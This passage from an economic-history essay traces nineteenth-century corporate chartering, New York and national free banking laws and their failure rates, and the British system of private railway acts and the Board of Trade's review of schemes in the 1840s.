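Britain made a similar change in two main steps. Promoters had needed a royal charter or a private act of Parliament to incorporate. The Joint Stock Companies Act 1844 let them incorporate by registering with a public official, but shareholders remained liable for all the company's debts. Parliament allowed limited liability in 1855 and made it simple to obtain with the Joint Stock Companies Act 1856. Any seven people could now form a limited company by signing and registering a memorandum of its name, purpose and capital, provided they put "Limited" after the name. Railway promoters still went to Parliament for private acts because they needed the power to take land.

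### How general the early acts were

Legislatures used some of these acts as industrial policy. Pennsylvania's legislature wanted large ironworks that used coke or mineral coal, so its 1836 act applied only to companies that made iron from ore with those fuels, and it required them to have at least $100,000 of capital, the most that New York allowed. The act also required the attorney general and the governor to examine each certificate, and the governor could refuse one if he doubted that the business was lawful or that the investors had paid in the capital. In 1849 Pennsylvania opened its law to many more industries and dropped the governor's veto.

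Several Southern states went further. In Mississippi the governor could withhold approval entirely "if deemed expedient by him", so the general law was in effect a discretionary licence. Louisiana and Virginia gave similar powers to judges. Georgia offered its law to "free white citizens", and Maryland, a border state, barred free Black people from forming corporations. The Georgia and Maryland statutes named no individuals and published their criteria, so they pass most of the tests for a general law, but they unjustly excluded people by race. Hayek hoped that lawmakers would not oppress people with rules that also bound the lawmakers themselves, but this protection fails when they can write rules for a class they don't belong to.

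The remaining acts varied widely. Iowa's 1847 act let even one person form a company, exempt his private property from its debts and run it as he pleased, though only for twenty years. Wisconsin's 1849 act gave shareholders unlimited liability and one vote each, regardless of how many shares they held. The state removed both rules in 1858. Jacksonian Democrats, who distrusted corporate privilege, controlled both legislatures when the acts passed. Hilt suggests that Iowa's legislators wanted to destroy the privilege by giving it to everybody, while Wisconsin's wanted to restrain the companies.

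Hilt also compared the terms of all 27 acts as they stood in 1860. About half limited a company's debts, 55 per cent required an annual report, and 41 per cent capped its capital. Only 11 per cent still listed the permitted industries. Many of these terms protected creditors, the third parties most likely to suffer when a company with limited liability failed. Capital caps, by contrast, meant that the largest businesses still needed a special charter from the legislature.

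### Special charters beside general acts

The largest businesses weren't the only ones that still wanted the legislature's help once a general law existed. In several states most companies went on asking for special charters, as figures collected by Butler show:

| State and type of company | Years | General law | Special act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, business corporations | 1848–71 | 143 | 1,130 |
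| New Jersey, general business | 1858–75 | 358 | 702 |
| New England, all companies | 1863–75 | 2,185 | 2,390 |

Wisconsin's constitution of 1848 supposedly restricted special charters to cases that a general law could not meet. New York's constitution of 1846 had the same exception but let the legislature judge when it applied, and in 1872 the governor was still asking for a stricter rule. In New England, the share of companies that used the general laws varied by industry, and was about 65 per cent in manufacturing and mining.

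Companies had good reasons to prefer a special charter. It could free directors from personal liability, allow more capital and more debt, exempt the company from taxes, or spare it from publishing its accounts. It also carried prestige, which helped to sell shares. Promoters thought it safer too, because a legislature could tighten the general law for every company in one vote but would have to change special charters one at a time. These businessmen thought they could plan better with a special charter than under the general law, whereas Hayek argued that general rules let people plan.

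Butler thinks legislators kept both systems on purpose, so that they could quiet critics by offering small firms an inferior charter for a modest fee and still sell a better one to firms willing to pay more. The legal historian Willard Hurst attributed the delay more to inefficiency than to corruption. The counts fit either view, because companies would turn to special acts if legislators failed to update the general law, whether out of greed or slowness. Butler also accepts that special charters were useful, because promoters used them to negotiate new terms as business changed, and legislatures later included many of those terms in general laws.

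Legislatures kept granting special charters well after 1870. Hamill and her research assistants found 19,998 granted from 1875 onwards in states that also had general incorporation laws. When Delaware's constitutional convention met in December 1896, 34 state constitutions required general incorporation, but lobbyists in Delaware were still pushing "wild-cat schemes" through the legislature for a fee, according to the magazine Delaware Lawyer (2021).

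### Why the states gave up special acts

A general incorporation act added a second way to get a charter, but legislatures could still grant charters by special act unless the state constitution banned them. Most states eventually went further and required that laws on every subject be general. The rival explanations are easier to judge if these steps are considered separately.

In *Economic Crisis, General Laws, and the Mid-Nineteenth-Century Transformation of American Political Economy*, Lamoreaux and Wallis (2020) attribute the constitutional clauses to the debt crisis that followed the financial panic of 1837. Favours held political factions together, so even politicians who had denounced them in opposition granted them once in office. In the mid-1830s Indiana's leaders wanted a canal across the middle of the state, and won votes for it by adding costly local projects in other members'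 districts. Indiana defaulted in 1841, one of eight states that, along with the Territory of Florida, defaulted in 1841 and 1842. Critics blamed the debts on legislators who cared only about favours for their own districts. In 1851 Indiana adopted a constitution that banned special charters and many other special acts, and required laws to "be general and of uniform operation throughout the state". Almost every other state eventually copied the requirement.

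The best evidence of the constitutional clauses' effect comes from *Democracy, Capitalism, and Equality* (Lamoreaux and Wallis 2023), which counts the laws passed before and after them. Indiana, which changed its constitution in 1851, passed 550 laws in 1850, 43 of them general, and 114 in 1855, 74 of them general. Neighboring Illinois kept passing special acts until its constitution changed in 1870. It passed 843 laws in 1865, 49 of them general, and 90 in 1875, 43 of them general. Since the two states had similar economies and changed their constitutions nineteen years apart, the clauses probably caused the fall in the number of laws.

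The link from the debt crisis to the clauses is weaker. Indiana took ten years to act, and Illinois, which also defaulted, took almost thirty. Arkansas, Florida and Mississippi defaulted too, but their new constitutions did not ban special charters at first. The crisis also cannot explain the general acts of New York in 1811 or Connecticut in 1837.

Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast proposed a much broader theory in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009). In most societies, they argued, ruling groups keep the peace among themselves by reserving valuable privileges, above all the right to form organisations, for their own supporters. They called this a limited-access order. In an open-access order almost anybody can form an organisation, so rulers cannot use that right to reward loyalty. The theory explains why special charters were so hard to abolish, since every faction depended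 on them. It is less useful for explaining when reform happened, and Lamoreaux and Wallis call the first American reforms unintended results of quarrels within the elite. Their international evidence compares national income with a score for democracy, which does not measure whether laws are general, and they present it only as a correlation.

Hilt's figures also complicate the theory. Maine, New Hampshire, Rhode Island, Delaware and South Carolina had no general act for manufacturers in 1860. Yet by 1840 these five states had granted more than twice as many business charters per head as the others. Most of the five were small, so promoters could easily reach the state capital, and investors could easily take their money to a bigger state nearby. A legislature that approved almost every petition left little room for favouritism, even though it kept the power to refuse.

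Butler also starts from the threat that investors will leave. He treats each legislature as a monopolist that would sell charters until competition made them worthless. He argues that railways created a national market and that *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) forbade states to exclude companies chartered elsewhere, so a company could incorporate in whichever state had the best law. But in that case the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's power to require a licence from out-of-state insurers, because it held that insurance was not interstate commerce. The decision at most implied protection for other businesses. A bigger difficulty is that 27 general acts were in force before the decision. Butler replies that those acts did not end special chartering, and that where it ended early, constitutional conventions had taken the power from legislators who wanted to keep it. He describes his evidence as qualitative.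 Competition better explains later events, such as New Jersey's decision in 1889 to loosen its law to attract companies from other states.

### Whether more companies formed

New Jersey offers the clearest comparison because its records cover both special charters and general incorporation. The state incorporated 145 companies a year between 1866 and 1875, most of them by special act. It banned special charters in 1875, and in the 1880s, before it began trying to attract companies from elsewhere, it incorporated 386 a year. American business was growing quickly in those years, so the ban doesn't explain the whole increase.

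Lamoreaux and Wallis compare New Jersey with Ohio, which had banned special charters in 1851. In the decade after the Civil War, Ohio formed 2.2 times as many companies as New Jersey. The ratio fell to 1.5 in the 1880s, once both states relied on general laws. The fall supports their case, but the earlier ratio doesn't, because Ohio had nearly three times New Jersey's population and so formed fewer companies per head. Hilt warns that comparisons between states tend to understate the effect of general acts, since the states without them were often the most generous with special charters.

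In the last third of the nineteenth century, the share of new corporations with less than $100,000 of capital rose from about 10 per cent to about 75 per cent in Maryland, and from 40 or 50 per cent to more than 80 per cent in Ohio. Small companies gained more from a law that required only a certificate, because large ones could afford to send a lobbyist to the state capital.

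## Banks: free entry under general statutes, 1837–1914

A badly run bank in the early United States could hurt people who had never dealt with it. Before the Civil War the federal government issued almost no paper money, and people paid one another with notes printed by individual banks. Each note was a promise to pay its face value in gold or silver coin, called specie, to anyone who brought it to the bank. A farmer who took a $5 note for his wheat could lose the $5 if the bank failed while he still held the note. Dwyer (1996), in *Wildcat Banking, Banking Panics, and Free Banking in the United States*, treats enforcing that promise as a major issue for any law on note-issuing banks.

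### The Albany Regency and its banks

A New York manufacturer without a charter could still trade as a partnership, but a banker could not. Restraining acts, the last passed in 1818, barred any person or company from running a deposit and lending office, or issuing notes as money, unless a statute authorised it.

Bodenhorn (2006), in *Bank Chartering and Political Corruption in Antebellum New York*, traces the consequences, starting with the first bribery accusations in 1803 and 1804. In 1812 the promoters of the Bank of America (unrelated to the modern bank) wanted a capital of $6 million, six times that of the largest bank in New York City. They were Federalists facing a Republican legislature, so they hired two prominent Republicans as lobbyists. Governor Tompkins accused five legislators of taking bribes and sent both houses home for sixty days, but the legislature approved the charter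 shortly after it reconvened. One of the promoters' agents, a former clergyman, went to the state penitentiary. The case against the two chief lobbyists collapsed when a senator and the speaker of the Assembly refused to testify.

New York's constitution of 1821 required two-thirds of both houses to approve any bank charter. Supporters expected only deserving banks to get through, while critics replied that promoters would have to persuade more legislators, by whatever means. The clause reduced the number of banks. The state chartered twelve between 1821 and 1828, none of them in the last three of those years, although 30 of the 40 existing banks had charters due to expire within five years.

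Martin Van Buren, who became governor of New York in 1829, led the Democratic faction that its opponents called the Albany Regency. His Safety Fund Act of that year required every newly chartered or rechartered bank to pay into a common fund for the creditors of any member that failed. With this insurance, legislators worried less about letting in a bad banker, and they chartered 64 new banks by 1836. The original proposal had also included free entry and notes secured by bonds, but Van Buren rejected both because his party would have lost its control of charters.

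The Regency's leaders used that control to reward supporters more than to enrich themselves. Between 1830 and 1837 the Assembly received 535 petitions for bank charters. Its committees drafted 236 bills, the Assembly passed 134, and 53 became law. Petitioners who offered bribes usually promised a legislator free shares in the proposed bank, which cost them nothing if the charter failed. Some legislators did not regard shares as a bribe. After Alvah Bebee was indicted in 1833 for bribing an assemblyman, his lawyer complained that other members had openly taken stock in banks whose charters they had voted on. The House reprimanded Bebee and let him go.

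The party could also decide who owned the new bank, because each charter named administrators to distribute the shares. More than 500 people applied for shares in the Jefferson County Bank of Watertown in 1836. Five of its nine administrators belonged to Van Buren's party, and they outvoted the others on how to divide the stock. Each of the nine took 250 shares, the legal limit, and seven other men together took 7,695 of the 12,000. By the time the state's bank commissioners investigated, 36 men held all the shares. City bank shares regularly sold at 25 to 30 per cent above face value, so an allocation was likely to be very profitable.

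Bodenhorn takes the figures on petitions, and many of the bribery stories, from the *Albany Evening Journal*, an opposition newspaper with a strong motive to print damaging claims. The Watertown figures are harder to dismiss because they come from commissioners whom the Regency itself appointed and who thought the case typical.

Massachusetts also chartered banks by special act, but from the 1820s its legislature granted charters freely, partly because it taxed bank capital and each new bank added revenue. Bodenhorn (2004), in *Free Banking and Bank Entry in Nineteenth-Century New York*, compared counties of similar population and growth in the 1830s and found that those in New York gained new banks at about a fifth of the Massachusetts rate. Special acts kept banks scarce in New York because those who controlled the legislature benefited from the scarcity.

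### Why New York gave up its charters

The Regency's monopoly lasted until a new opposition began to campaign mainly against privilege. In 1826 William Morgan, a stonemason who had threatened to publish the secrets of Freemasonry, was kidnapped and disappeared, and officials with Masonic connections obstructed the investigation. The Anti-Masonic Party grew out of the scandal and soon attacked political favours of every kind. Its supporters in western New York also had a practical grievance, because in 1830 two-thirds of the state's counties had no bank.

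Two bills to open up banking failed in 1837, largely because the attorney general believed they would create corporations without the two-thirds vote required by the constitution. That requirement, meant to limit corruption in chartering, was now blocking reform of the charter system. Then a financial panic forced banks to stop paying specie, and the opposition Whigs won the legislature that autumn. A Senate committee called chartering "utterly at war with equal rights and free government". Governor William Marcy, a Regency man, disliked losing the patronage but signed the Free Banking Act in April 1838.

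### How a free bank worked

Free banking meant free entry, and Dwyer defines it by the absence of any discretionary approval. The banks themselves had a good deal of regulation to obey. Under the New York act a bank worked as follows:

1. The founders raised a minimum capital, which was much lower for a bank with one or two owners than for a company with many shareholders. No official asked whether the town needed a bank.
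2. They deposited approved government bonds, or mortgages on improved land free of other debts, with the state comptroller.
3. The comptroller gave them engraved notes in return, and they lent these to customers. The bank went on collecting the interest on its bonds.
4. Anyone holding a note could bring it to the bank and demand specie at face value.
5. If the bank refused, the holder could complain to the comptroller, who gave it ten days to pay. If it still did not, he closed it, sold the bonds and divided the proceeds among the noteholders.

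*New Evidence on the Free Banking Era* (Rolnick and Weber 1983) stresses that a bank could lose its business for refusing to redeem even one noteholder's notes. Depositors had no claim on the bonds that backed the notes and ranked as ordinary creditors. The act did not limit how much a bank could accept in deposits.

Suppose a bank in Utica buys $100,000 of bonds at face value, deposits them with the comptroller and receives $100,000 of notes. The bonds' market value then falls to $80,000. If the bank cannot pay specie, the comptroller sells the bonds and noteholders get 80 cents on the dollar. Most free banking laws also gave noteholders first claim on the bank's other assets, so they recover the remaining $20,000 if enough of its borrowers repay. The banker need not have been dishonest, but he must now find $100,000 in specie to get back bonds worth $80,000, and he may prefer to default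 if he has little else to lose.

A different problem arises if the bonds already stand at 80 when he buys them. The outcome then depends on how the comptroller values them:

| | Bonds bought at 100, later fall to 80 | Bonds bought at 80, state counts them at 100 | Bonds bought at 80, state counts them at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker pays for bonds | $100,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Notes he receives | $100,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
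| Sale of bonds raises | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Noteholders recover from bonds | 80 cents | 80 cents | Full value |
| Banker's gain if he spends the notes and disappears | None | $20,000 | None |

In the middle column, the state has made fraud profitable for anyone who can raise $80,000. Valuing bonds at the market price removes that profit but does not protect noteholders if the price falls later. To protect them, the bank has to deposit more than a dollar of bonds for each dollar of notes, or add to its deposit when the price drops.

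### Michigan, 1837

Michigan passed its free banking law a year before New York, using a bill that New York's legislature had debated and rejected, and the results gave free banking a bad reputation.

The main fault was that Michigan accepted mortgages on local land and the personal bonds of local landowners as collateral. It did so at the end of a land boom, and these assets could not be sold quickly for anything like their stated value. The panic of 1837 made things worse, because Michigan let its banks suspend specie payments and for a time allowed new banks to open under the suspension. A founder could then issue notes without having to redeem them, which removed the discipline that was supposed to make free entry safe.

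The historian Bray Hammond, quoted by Rolnick and Weber, described how banks in Michigan, Wisconsin and Illinois deceived examiners with kegs of nails covered by a layer of coin, which were moved overnight from bank to bank just ahead of the examiner. Such stories gave rise to the term "wildcat bank", meaning a bank that put its redemption office in remote country where wildcats lived so that few noteholders would find it.

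Michigan prohibited free banking after 1839 and did not try it again until 1857. A fire destroyed the bank commissioners' records, so nobody can calculate what noteholders lost. Rolnick and Weber found one surviving report, from January 1839, on more than 20 free banks in liquidation. The commissioners were confident that all but two had enough assets to pay their noteholders, and Rolnick and Weber infer that historians have exaggerated the losses. This is weak evidence because the commissioners were estimating what the assets would fetch in a state where land prices had collapsed, and their report does not show what noteholders eventually received.

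Valuation at par, as in the middle column of the table, caused harm in other states. When Minnesota adopted free banking in 1858, it accepted state bonds at close to face value. These bonds had been issued to help railway companies, and investors would pay far less for them.

### How many free banks failed

Rolnick and Weber collected state auditors' reports for four states, choosing some with good reputations and some with bad ones. They counted a bank as failed only if it closed and paid its noteholders less than face value.

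| State | Free banks | Closed by 1863 | Failed, as share of banks with known redemption | Median years in business | Estimated noteholder losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 449 | 36% | 8% | 8 | $597,000 |
| Wisconsin | 140 | 56% | 26% | 4 | $503,000 |
| Indiana | 104 | 86% | 31% | 1 | $374,000 |
| Minnesota | 16 | 69% | 56% | Not estimated | $165,000 |

Of the 709 banks, 339 closed, but only 104 (15 per cent) of the 678 with usable records failed. Rolnick and Weber estimate the total loss at about $1.6 million, within a range of $1.4 million to $2.1 million. Earlier writers had suggested losses of millions in individual states. A person who picked a New York note at random in any year from 1843 and kept it until 1863 could expect to get at least 99 cents on the dollar. In Minnesota the expected value was 50 cents or less until the summer of 1859.

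These estimates leave out the losses of depositors and shareholders, which Rolnick and Weber could not calculate from their data, and the trouble of waiting for the auditor to pay. Economopoulos (1988) objected in *Illinois Free Banking Experience* that they also leave out Illinois. Between 1851 and 1861, 91 of that state's 112 free banks closed without being able to redeem their notes at par. Including Illinois would raise the failure rate from 15 per cent to about 25 per cent. The revised picture of free banking is still milder than the old one, but it depends a good deal on which states are counted.

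### Fraud or falling bonds

Rockoff (1974), in *The Free Banking Era*, complained that traditional accounts had never tried to measure the damage from wildcat banking. He argued that the trouble came from particular faults in the laws, above all letting banks value their bonds at par. If he was right, failures should have clustered where the state accepted bonds for more than they were worth, and the banks should have been short-lived.

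In *A New Explanation for Free Bank Failures*, Rolnick and Weber (1982) blamed falling bond prices instead. They found that most failures came when prices were falling, and concluded in *The Causes of Free Bank Failures* that falling prices explain far more failures than wildcatting does. In Wisconsin, for example, all the failures came in 1860 and 1861, when secession drove down the price of the Southern states' bonds that many of its banks had deposited. Noteholders in New York suffered more than half their losses before October 1841. The state's original act had accepted bonds from other states, several of which were about to default. New York soon stopped accepting such bonds.

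Indiana fits this explanation less well. Rolnick and Weber point out that only 14 per cent of free banks in New York, Wisconsin and Indiana lasted less than a year, which is little evidence of widespread wildcat banking. But by their figures, 48 of Indiana's 104 free banks lasted less than a year, and 30 of those never appeared in a report to the auditor. Yet when an Indiana bank failed, noteholders lost only 11 to 15 cents on the dollar, against 71 cents in Minnesota, so any swindles there were not very profitable.

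*Free Bank Failures* (Jaremski 2010) compares free banks with chartered banks and finds that free banks failed more often. It links the difference to the bonds free banks had to hold. Chartered banks, which could usually issue notes without depositing bonds, were less exposed when bond prices fell.

Both explanations concern the statute's rule about bonds, so they have more in common than the debate suggests. Chartering one bad bank by special act endangered only that bank's noteholders, but a general law that approved bad bonds led every free bank in the state to hold them, so all the banks got into trouble at the same time. Even so, the failures seem not to have set off wider panics. Rolnick and Weber (1985), in *Banking Instability and Regulation in the U.S. Free Banking Era*, found that free banks' problems were not contagious and suggested that the rules gave the public enough information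 to tell a sound bank from a weak one.

### More banks, but not much more capital

Free entry produced more banks. Bodenhorn's county study compares New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania in 1830–37 and 1850–57, two booms that each ended in a panic. After allowing for population and other differences, New York counties formed banks at about a fifth of the Massachusetts rate in the first period and at 1.2 to 1.5 times the Massachusetts rate in the second. Neither of the other states had changed its practice much, so New York's law was probably responsible for most of the change. Small bankers especially benefited. In 1850, 29 of New York's 47 individually owned banks had $20,000 of capital or less.

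Investment in banking did not rise correspondingly. Bank capital per head in New York was $15.15 in 1840 and $15.29 in 1850. It reached $28.72 by 1860, but Massachusetts then had $54. During the boom of the 1850s, capital per head grew by about $6 less in a typical New York county than in a similar one in Massachusetts.

Bodenhorn thinks the bond requirement was the reason. A free bank had to put much of its capital into bonds before it could issue notes, while an old chartered bank could issue notes worth up to twice its capital. In 1849, outside New York City and Albany, chartered banks lent $1.80 for each dollar of capital and free banks lent $1.18. This difference doesn't settle the matter, because a free bank also earned interest on its bonds, and the business looked profitable on paper. Bodenhorn leaves open why bankers did not do more of it.

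Massachusetts passed a free banking law in 1851, but hardly anyone used it, evidently because bankers saw a disadvantage in it. Two years later the legislature received 16 petitions for new special charters and 48 from existing banks that wanted more capital. A committee recommended rejecting the petitions and sending bankers to the general law, but the legislature kept granting charters. Manufacturers had often preferred special charters for much the same reason, since the general law offered them worse terms.

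Other studies disagree about how much free banking mattered, partly because they measure different things. Kenneth Ng found that bank assets did not grow faster in free banking states than in their regions or the nation. Bodenhorn objects that Ng relied on Louisiana, where strict rules on what banks could hold would have discouraged entry under any system. Andrew Economopoulos and Heather O'Neill studied ten free banking states and found that capital and net entry responded more strongly to economic conditions there than in states that kept legislative charters. *Banks, Free Banks, and U.S. Economic Growth* (Jaremski and Rousseau, 2013) used county data and found that free banks had little or no effect on growth, while chartered banks had a clear positive effect.

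Free banking also gets credit for some improvements that came before it. The share of New York counties without a bank fell from 66 per cent in 1830 to 27 per cent in 1837, while the Regency was still running a corrupt charter system that gave ownership of the banks to its allies. By 1857 the share had fallen to 5 per cent.

### The National Bank Acts of 1863 and 1864

By 1860 eighteen states, including Michigan and New York, had passed free banking laws. During the Civil War Congress adopted the same formula for the whole country, to create a uniform currency and find buyers for federal bonds. Under the National Bank Acts, any five people could form a national bank if they met the published conditions. The minimum capital was $50,000 in a place with up to 6,000 inhabitants, $100,000 in a larger town and $200,000 in a city of more than 50,000. From 1866 a federal tax of 10 per cent on state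 banks' notes drove them out of circulation.

Congress corrected the main faults of the state laws. A national bank could deposit only federal bonds, and it received notes for at most 90 per cent of the bonds' par or market value, whichever was lower. If the Utica bank had deposited $100,000 of bonds under these rules, it would have received $90,000 of notes. If the bonds had then fallen to 80 per cent of par, the Comptroller of the Currency, the new Treasury official in charge of the system, could have required the bank to make up the difference. If the bank had failed before doing so, the Treasury would have paid all the noteholders in full, including the farmer with the $5 note.

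The Comptroller kept some discretion over entry. He had to issue a certificate once he had checked that the founders had paid in the capital and met the other conditions. But he could withhold it if he had reason to suppose that the shareholders had formed the bank for anything other than the act's "legitimate objects", which the act did not define. A small-town bank that wanted to open with the $50,000 minimum capital also needed the Treasury Secretary's approval. In the terms used for the ferry, this was a licence as of right, with an exception that a suspicious or partisan official could have interpreted broadly.

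Congress's $300 million cap on all national bank notes created more discretion than either provision. Banks in the Northeast soon took most of the notes, so founders in Georgia could meet every condition and still get none. Officials in Washington had to decide who would get any notes that became available. Hayek's objection to official decisions about quantity applies here. Congress raised the cap in 1870 and abolished it in 1875.

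### Easier entry and riskier banks

The population thresholds allow an unusually good test of the effects of free entry. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, studied towns with populations near 6,000. When a census put a town over that threshold, anyone opening a national bank there needed $100,000 in capital instead of $50,000. Existing banks did not have to raise more capital, so those in towns just above the threshold had the same capital requirement as those just below it, but more protection from new competitors.

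Carlson, Correia and Luck found that where entry was easier, existing banks lent more, took more risks and were more likely to fail. The additional credit was associated with more local economic activity. Their design addresses a weakness in earlier studies, which had to compare states that chose their own banking laws. However, it measures only the effect of a higher capital requirement in fairly small towns, and does not directly estimate the effect of letting an official refuse an applicant outright.

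Their result concerns how much existing banks lent, while the finding that free entry added little to bank capital in New York concerns how much investors put in, so the two need not conflict. Deposits were also a larger source of funds by the late nineteenth century, so banks depended less on notes that tied up their capital in bonds.

Deposits also moved the risk, because no federal bonds backed them and depositors in a failed national bank had to wait to see what its loans would fetch. Panics in 1873, 1893 and 1907 showed that safe notes did not make the banking system safe, although runs may not have been the main reason individual banks failed. The Cato Institute's *Why Do Banks Fail?* reports that, before federal deposit insurance, the Comptroller's office attributed most failures to losses, fraud or outside economic shocks. It attributed fewer than 2 per cent of the failures it classified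 to runs and shortages of cash.

### What free entry bought and what it cost

Free banking's clearest benefit to New York was political. The legislature passed no more bank charters before the Civil War, and a party could no longer reward its supporters with bank shares. The state also got far more banks, many of them small. The case that free banking made the state richer is weak, and Massachusetts did better by granting special charters to almost anyone who asked. That approach required legislators who were willing to say yes, and New York's had been unwilling for thirty years.

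The losses fell mainly on noteholders and depositors who had no part in running the banks. Noteholders in the four states that Rolnick and Weber studied lost about $1.6 million over a quarter of a century. Much of that was avoidable, since better collateral rules later ended such losses without letting any official choose bankers. Congress found no similar cure for depositors before 1914. The evidence from towns with populations near 6,000 suggests that some of the depositors' risk came from competition itself, so the state could not have removed it just by correcting the list of bonds. Legislators who wanted the additional lending had to accept more bank failures or find another way to protect depositors.

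Bankers lost their right of entry after the much larger failures of the 1930s. *"Special," Vestigial, or Visionary?* (Hockett and Omarova, 2016) describes a bank charter today as a conditional privilege, as all corporate charters once were.

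## Railways: private acts, general statutes and commissions, 1821–1893

A national bank could open once its founders met the published conditions, but a railway also needed the land along its route, and a single owner who refused to sell could stop it. British promoters therefore needed a private act of Parliament (the British term for a special act) for almost every line. Parliament gradually supplemented these acts with general rules on safety, fares and land. American states also began with special charters. Some then opened railway building to anyone who met set conditions, and several created commissions to control what railways charged.

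### Why a railway needed its own act

The Stockton and Darlington Railway, the first public railway to use steam locomotives, obtained its act in 1821, after Parliament rejected an earlier bill. The act made the investors a corporation and let them take land from unwilling owners in return for compensation.

Someone who could buy the whole route did not need these powers. The Earl of Eglinton owned a harbour in Ayrshire, and the local railway charged more to carry goods there than to a rival port. He sent agents to buy land for his own mineral line alongside the railway. Robert Wallace, the MP for Greenock, said in Parliament that the directors then offered to lower their charges (Hansard). Few promoters were as rich as the earl, and a line between two cities crossed a great many estates.

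Promoters started work well before the parliamentary session. By 30 November they had to deposit plans of the line, and a book listing the properties it would cross, with an official in each county. Parliament then checked whether they had followed its Standing Orders, the rules on notices and documents. If the bill passed its second reading, a Commons committee heard barristers and witnesses for the promoters, rival companies and landowners. A bill that passed the Commons went to the House of Lords, where the promoters had to make their case again.

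Landowners could lobby as well as testify. Colonel Sibthorp, another MP, recalled that in 1836 some of them had pressed him to oppose a railway because it came too near their property. The same men later recommended a similar bill for a line that did not touch their land.

Promoting a private railway bill was expensive. In a debate of early 1845, reported in Hansard's *Private Committees*, the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, said that promoters had spent more than £75,000 on the Rugby and Stafford bill, which failed. Wallace knew of a bill that had cost £100,000. *The early British railway system, the Casson counterfactual* (Odlyzko, 2016) puts the average cost of British lines in 1844 at £34,000 a mile, so £75,000 would have built about two miles of railway. Peel blamed the barristers' long speeches for most of the expense. Opponents also had a reason to prolong the hearings, since a bill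 that ran out of time was lost for the year. By July 1845 one committee had spent fourteen weeks on the London and York bill.

### General rules on top of private acts

According to The Peel Web, a history site, an act of 1840 let the Board of Trade, a government department, inspect every line before it opened. An act of 1842 strengthened this power by letting the Board postpone an opening for a month at a time if an inspector reported that incomplete works or too few staff would endanger the public. The company had to pass a check before it could carry passengers, but the inspector could consider only safety, not whether the town already had a line.

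William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, went further in the Railway Regulation Act 1844. Companies that obtained new powers from Parliament had to run at least one train a day in each direction that stopped at every station, averaged at least 12 miles an hour and protected third-class passengers from the weather. Their fare could be no more than a penny a mile. The act also gave the government an option to buy new lines after twenty-one years, but no government used it.

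According to Hansard, the Commons heard in 1845 that nearly all the companies covered by the act had complied with the rule on cheap trains. But Wallace complained that these trains ran at such inconvenient hours that a workman could not leave London on one and return the same day, and often had to pay for second class. The act had anticipated this problem by letting the Board of Trade regulate the hours. Unlike a fixed fare, which was easy to write into a general law, a useful timetable required someone's judgement.

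Parliament then standardised much of the private act itself. The Companies Clauses, Lands Clauses and Railways Clauses Acts of 1845 set out terms that applied to each new railway unless its own act changed them. If a landowner and a company could not agree on a price, the Lands Clauses Act provided for arbitration or a jury in larger cases. The Railways Clauses Act required companies to fence the line, build crossings for farmers whose fields it divided, and charge the same toll for similar traffic. Promoters had less to draft but still needed the legislature's approval, as they did under the American general regulating statutes.

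### Dalhousie's board

In 1844 a Commons committee led by Gladstone recommended that the Board of Trade examine every railway scheme before Parliament considered it. The Earl of Dalhousie chaired the five-man board that did this work, and critics called its members the "Five Kings". They had to look for threats to public safety, mergers, branch lines meant only to obstruct a rival, and routes that served the district badly. They could recommend one scheme over another, but Parliament would still decide.

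The board's opinions were worth large sums. Viscount Howick told the Commons that speculators had agreed to pay a £20 premium on each London and York share if the board favoured the line. The line had 60,000 shares, so one favourable report could transfer £1.2 million from some investors to others.

In a speech to the Lords reported by Hansard, Dalhousie described his elaborate precautions against leaks. He wrote his opinion of a scheme on the papers, locked them in a box and handed it to another member of the board in person. Each member added his comments and passed the box on. The board announced its decision on the day it was made, and a member wrote the notice himself so that no clerk would see it. The editor of the official *Gazette* received the notice so close to four o'clock that he could not have reached the Stock Exchange before it closed.

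People suspected the board of bias anyway. Its first decision favoured the Great Western company over the South-Western, and a newspaper suggested giving each member a Great Western porter's badge. The board then preferred the South-Eastern's lines in Kent, and critics pointed out that the company's manager was the brother of Captain O'Brien, a board member. Dalhousie replied that O'Brien had sold all his railway shares three months before the board began its reviews, and had kept out of the South-Eastern decision as far as his duties allowed.

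He also had a better explanation for the decision. The South-Eastern had offered to charge passengers from London to Dover for 74 miles, the length of the shortest practicable route, although its own line was 88 miles long. It also promised covered third-class carriages and an electric telegraph, and agreed to let the government buy its old lines as well as its new ones. No general statute required as much, but a board that can choose between applicants can bargain for such terms on the public's behalf. The drawback is that outsiders find it hard to tell whether the board chose an applicant for its terms or as a favour.

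The board's procedure made this harder, because it met in private and did not let companies answer their rivals' arguments face to face. Howick, who had supported one of the schemes, got half an hour to state his side's case. He contrasted the board's private meetings with the courts, which would hear even a dispute over a basket of oranges in public.

Ministers insisted that the reports were only advice. Lord Brougham thought this made no practical difference, because no one would invest in a line that the board had condemned. He predicted that Parliament would follow the reports exactly. If he was right, the board had created de facto licensing, in which firms need official consent although no statute requires a licence.

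Dalhousie's own figures largely support Brougham. In July 1845, according to Hansard's *Railways and the Board of Trade*, he said that the board had reported on 247 schemes, of which promoters had withdrawn 58 and the Commons had decided 151. The Commons had confirmed the board's opinion on 123 and departed from it on 15, six of them in a dispute over the width of the track. He didn't account for the other 13, but even if the Commons rejected the board's view on all of them, it still agreed with the board about four times out of five. MPs weren't necessarily deferring to the board, since they might have reached the same conclusions without its reports.

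Dalhousie gave these figures while announcing that the board would stop judging the merits of schemes. MPs resented the board, and one asked, according to Hansard, whether their committees were to be its "mere puppets". Others complained that its notices in the *Gazette* encouraged gambling in shares. Brougham compared the new arrangement to a decomposing corpse.

### Could the board have controlled the railway mania?

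Promoters brought even more schemes to Parliament in 1846, and investors lost heavily as railway shares fell by almost two-thirds between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. The economic historian Mark Casson argues that Parliament should have kept the board and given it more power. In *The World's First Railway System* he designed a 13,000-mile network that could have served Britain as well as the 20,000 miles it had by 1914, at about three-quarters of the construction cost.

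Odlyzko accepts Casson's estimate of the waste but doubts that the board would have prevented it. Parliament passed 121 railway acts from 249 schemes in 1845, with the board's advice, and 272 from 558 in 1846, without it, approving 49 per cent in both years. The equal rates are weak evidence that the advice made no difference. If the schemes of 1846 were worse, as one would expect late in a mania, a committee with good advice should have approved a smaller share of them.

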